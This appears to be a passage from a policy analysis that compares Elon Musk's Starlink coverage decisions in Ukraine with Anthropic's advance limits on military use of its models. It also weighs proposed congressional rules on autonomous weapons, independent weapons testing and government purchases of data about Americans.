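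In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through SpaceX's Starlink network. Starlink did not work in Crimea, and Elon Musk refused an urgent request to extend it. He said later that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but later corrected this. Musk has also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without the government's approval and, if so, the decision was partly the government's.

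In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case, citing sources who said that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in late September 2022 in areas including parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. The sources said units lost contact with their drones and artillery. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the sources were right, one businessman interrupted an ally's offensive, and Ukraine's generals had no published rule they could have planned around.

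In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. But SpaceX has also used its control over the network to help Ukraine, working with the Ukrainian defence ministry in February 2026 to block terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

Musk and Amodei both refused a military customer. Musk refused a request about a particular attack because he feared escalation. Anthropic set two general limits before anyone signed a contract, and Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular operation. A general limit set in advance gives the customer time to find another supplier, which a refusal during an attack does not. The difference is smaller if Michael is right that Anthropic's leaders expected a telephone call before any exception to a red line, because they would then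 have been deciding on individual operations too.

The Pentagon dealt with the Starlink problem by changing who controlled the service. In June 2023 it confirmed a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, which put the terms in an agreement with the US government. SpaceX also sells Starshield, a separate version for governments, and Musk said in 2023 that the US government would own and control it. Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon much of this independence from its supplier, because Anthropic could neither see nor switch off the copies in use.

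### Could Congress set the limits?

Michael has argued that Congress should make the rules for the armed forces, and members of both parties have proposed some. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and letting AI launch nuclear weapons. These limits largely match Anthropic's, but they would apply to every supplier's model and to anything the Pentagon built itself.

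| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, 2026 | Ban killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation, and mass surveillance of Americans with AI | Not law; it expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, 2026 | Write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law | In negotiation with the House in mid-November |
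| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Require a court order before agencies buy certain data about Americans | Passed the House in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199; expired without a Senate vote |

The annual defence bill has the best chance of putting limits into law, because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely veto it. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. A separate bill would be more likely to be vetoed, and an override would need two thirds of both chambers, which the Democratic majorities elected in November do not have on their own.

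Slotkin's bill would put the decision about autonomous weapons where Michael says it belongs, but a permanent ban doesn't fit Amodei's argument about reliability well, because that reason for a ban weakens if models improve. Congress could also have reliability judged by someone who neither sells the weapon nor commands the troops. In 1983 it created a Pentagon office to oversee realistic tests of major weapons and report the results to Congress and the defence secretary. Congress could require the office's director to test an AI model for a particular kind of targeting before anyone deployed it. The office would need more staff to do this, but Hegseth cut its workforce by about half in May 2025.

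Tests would not help with surveillance, because the objection remains even if the software works perfectly. Americans have to decide through Congress how much of the data it buys about them the government may analyse. A majority of the House supported restrictions in the 2024 bill, despite opposition from the Biden administration. The bill was not aimed at AI, but requiring agencies to get a court order before buying the data would leave less for any model to analyse. A statutory ban on mass surveillance would need to define the term as carefully as a contract clause must, and it would need an inspector with access to the agencies' records of what they had asked the models to do.
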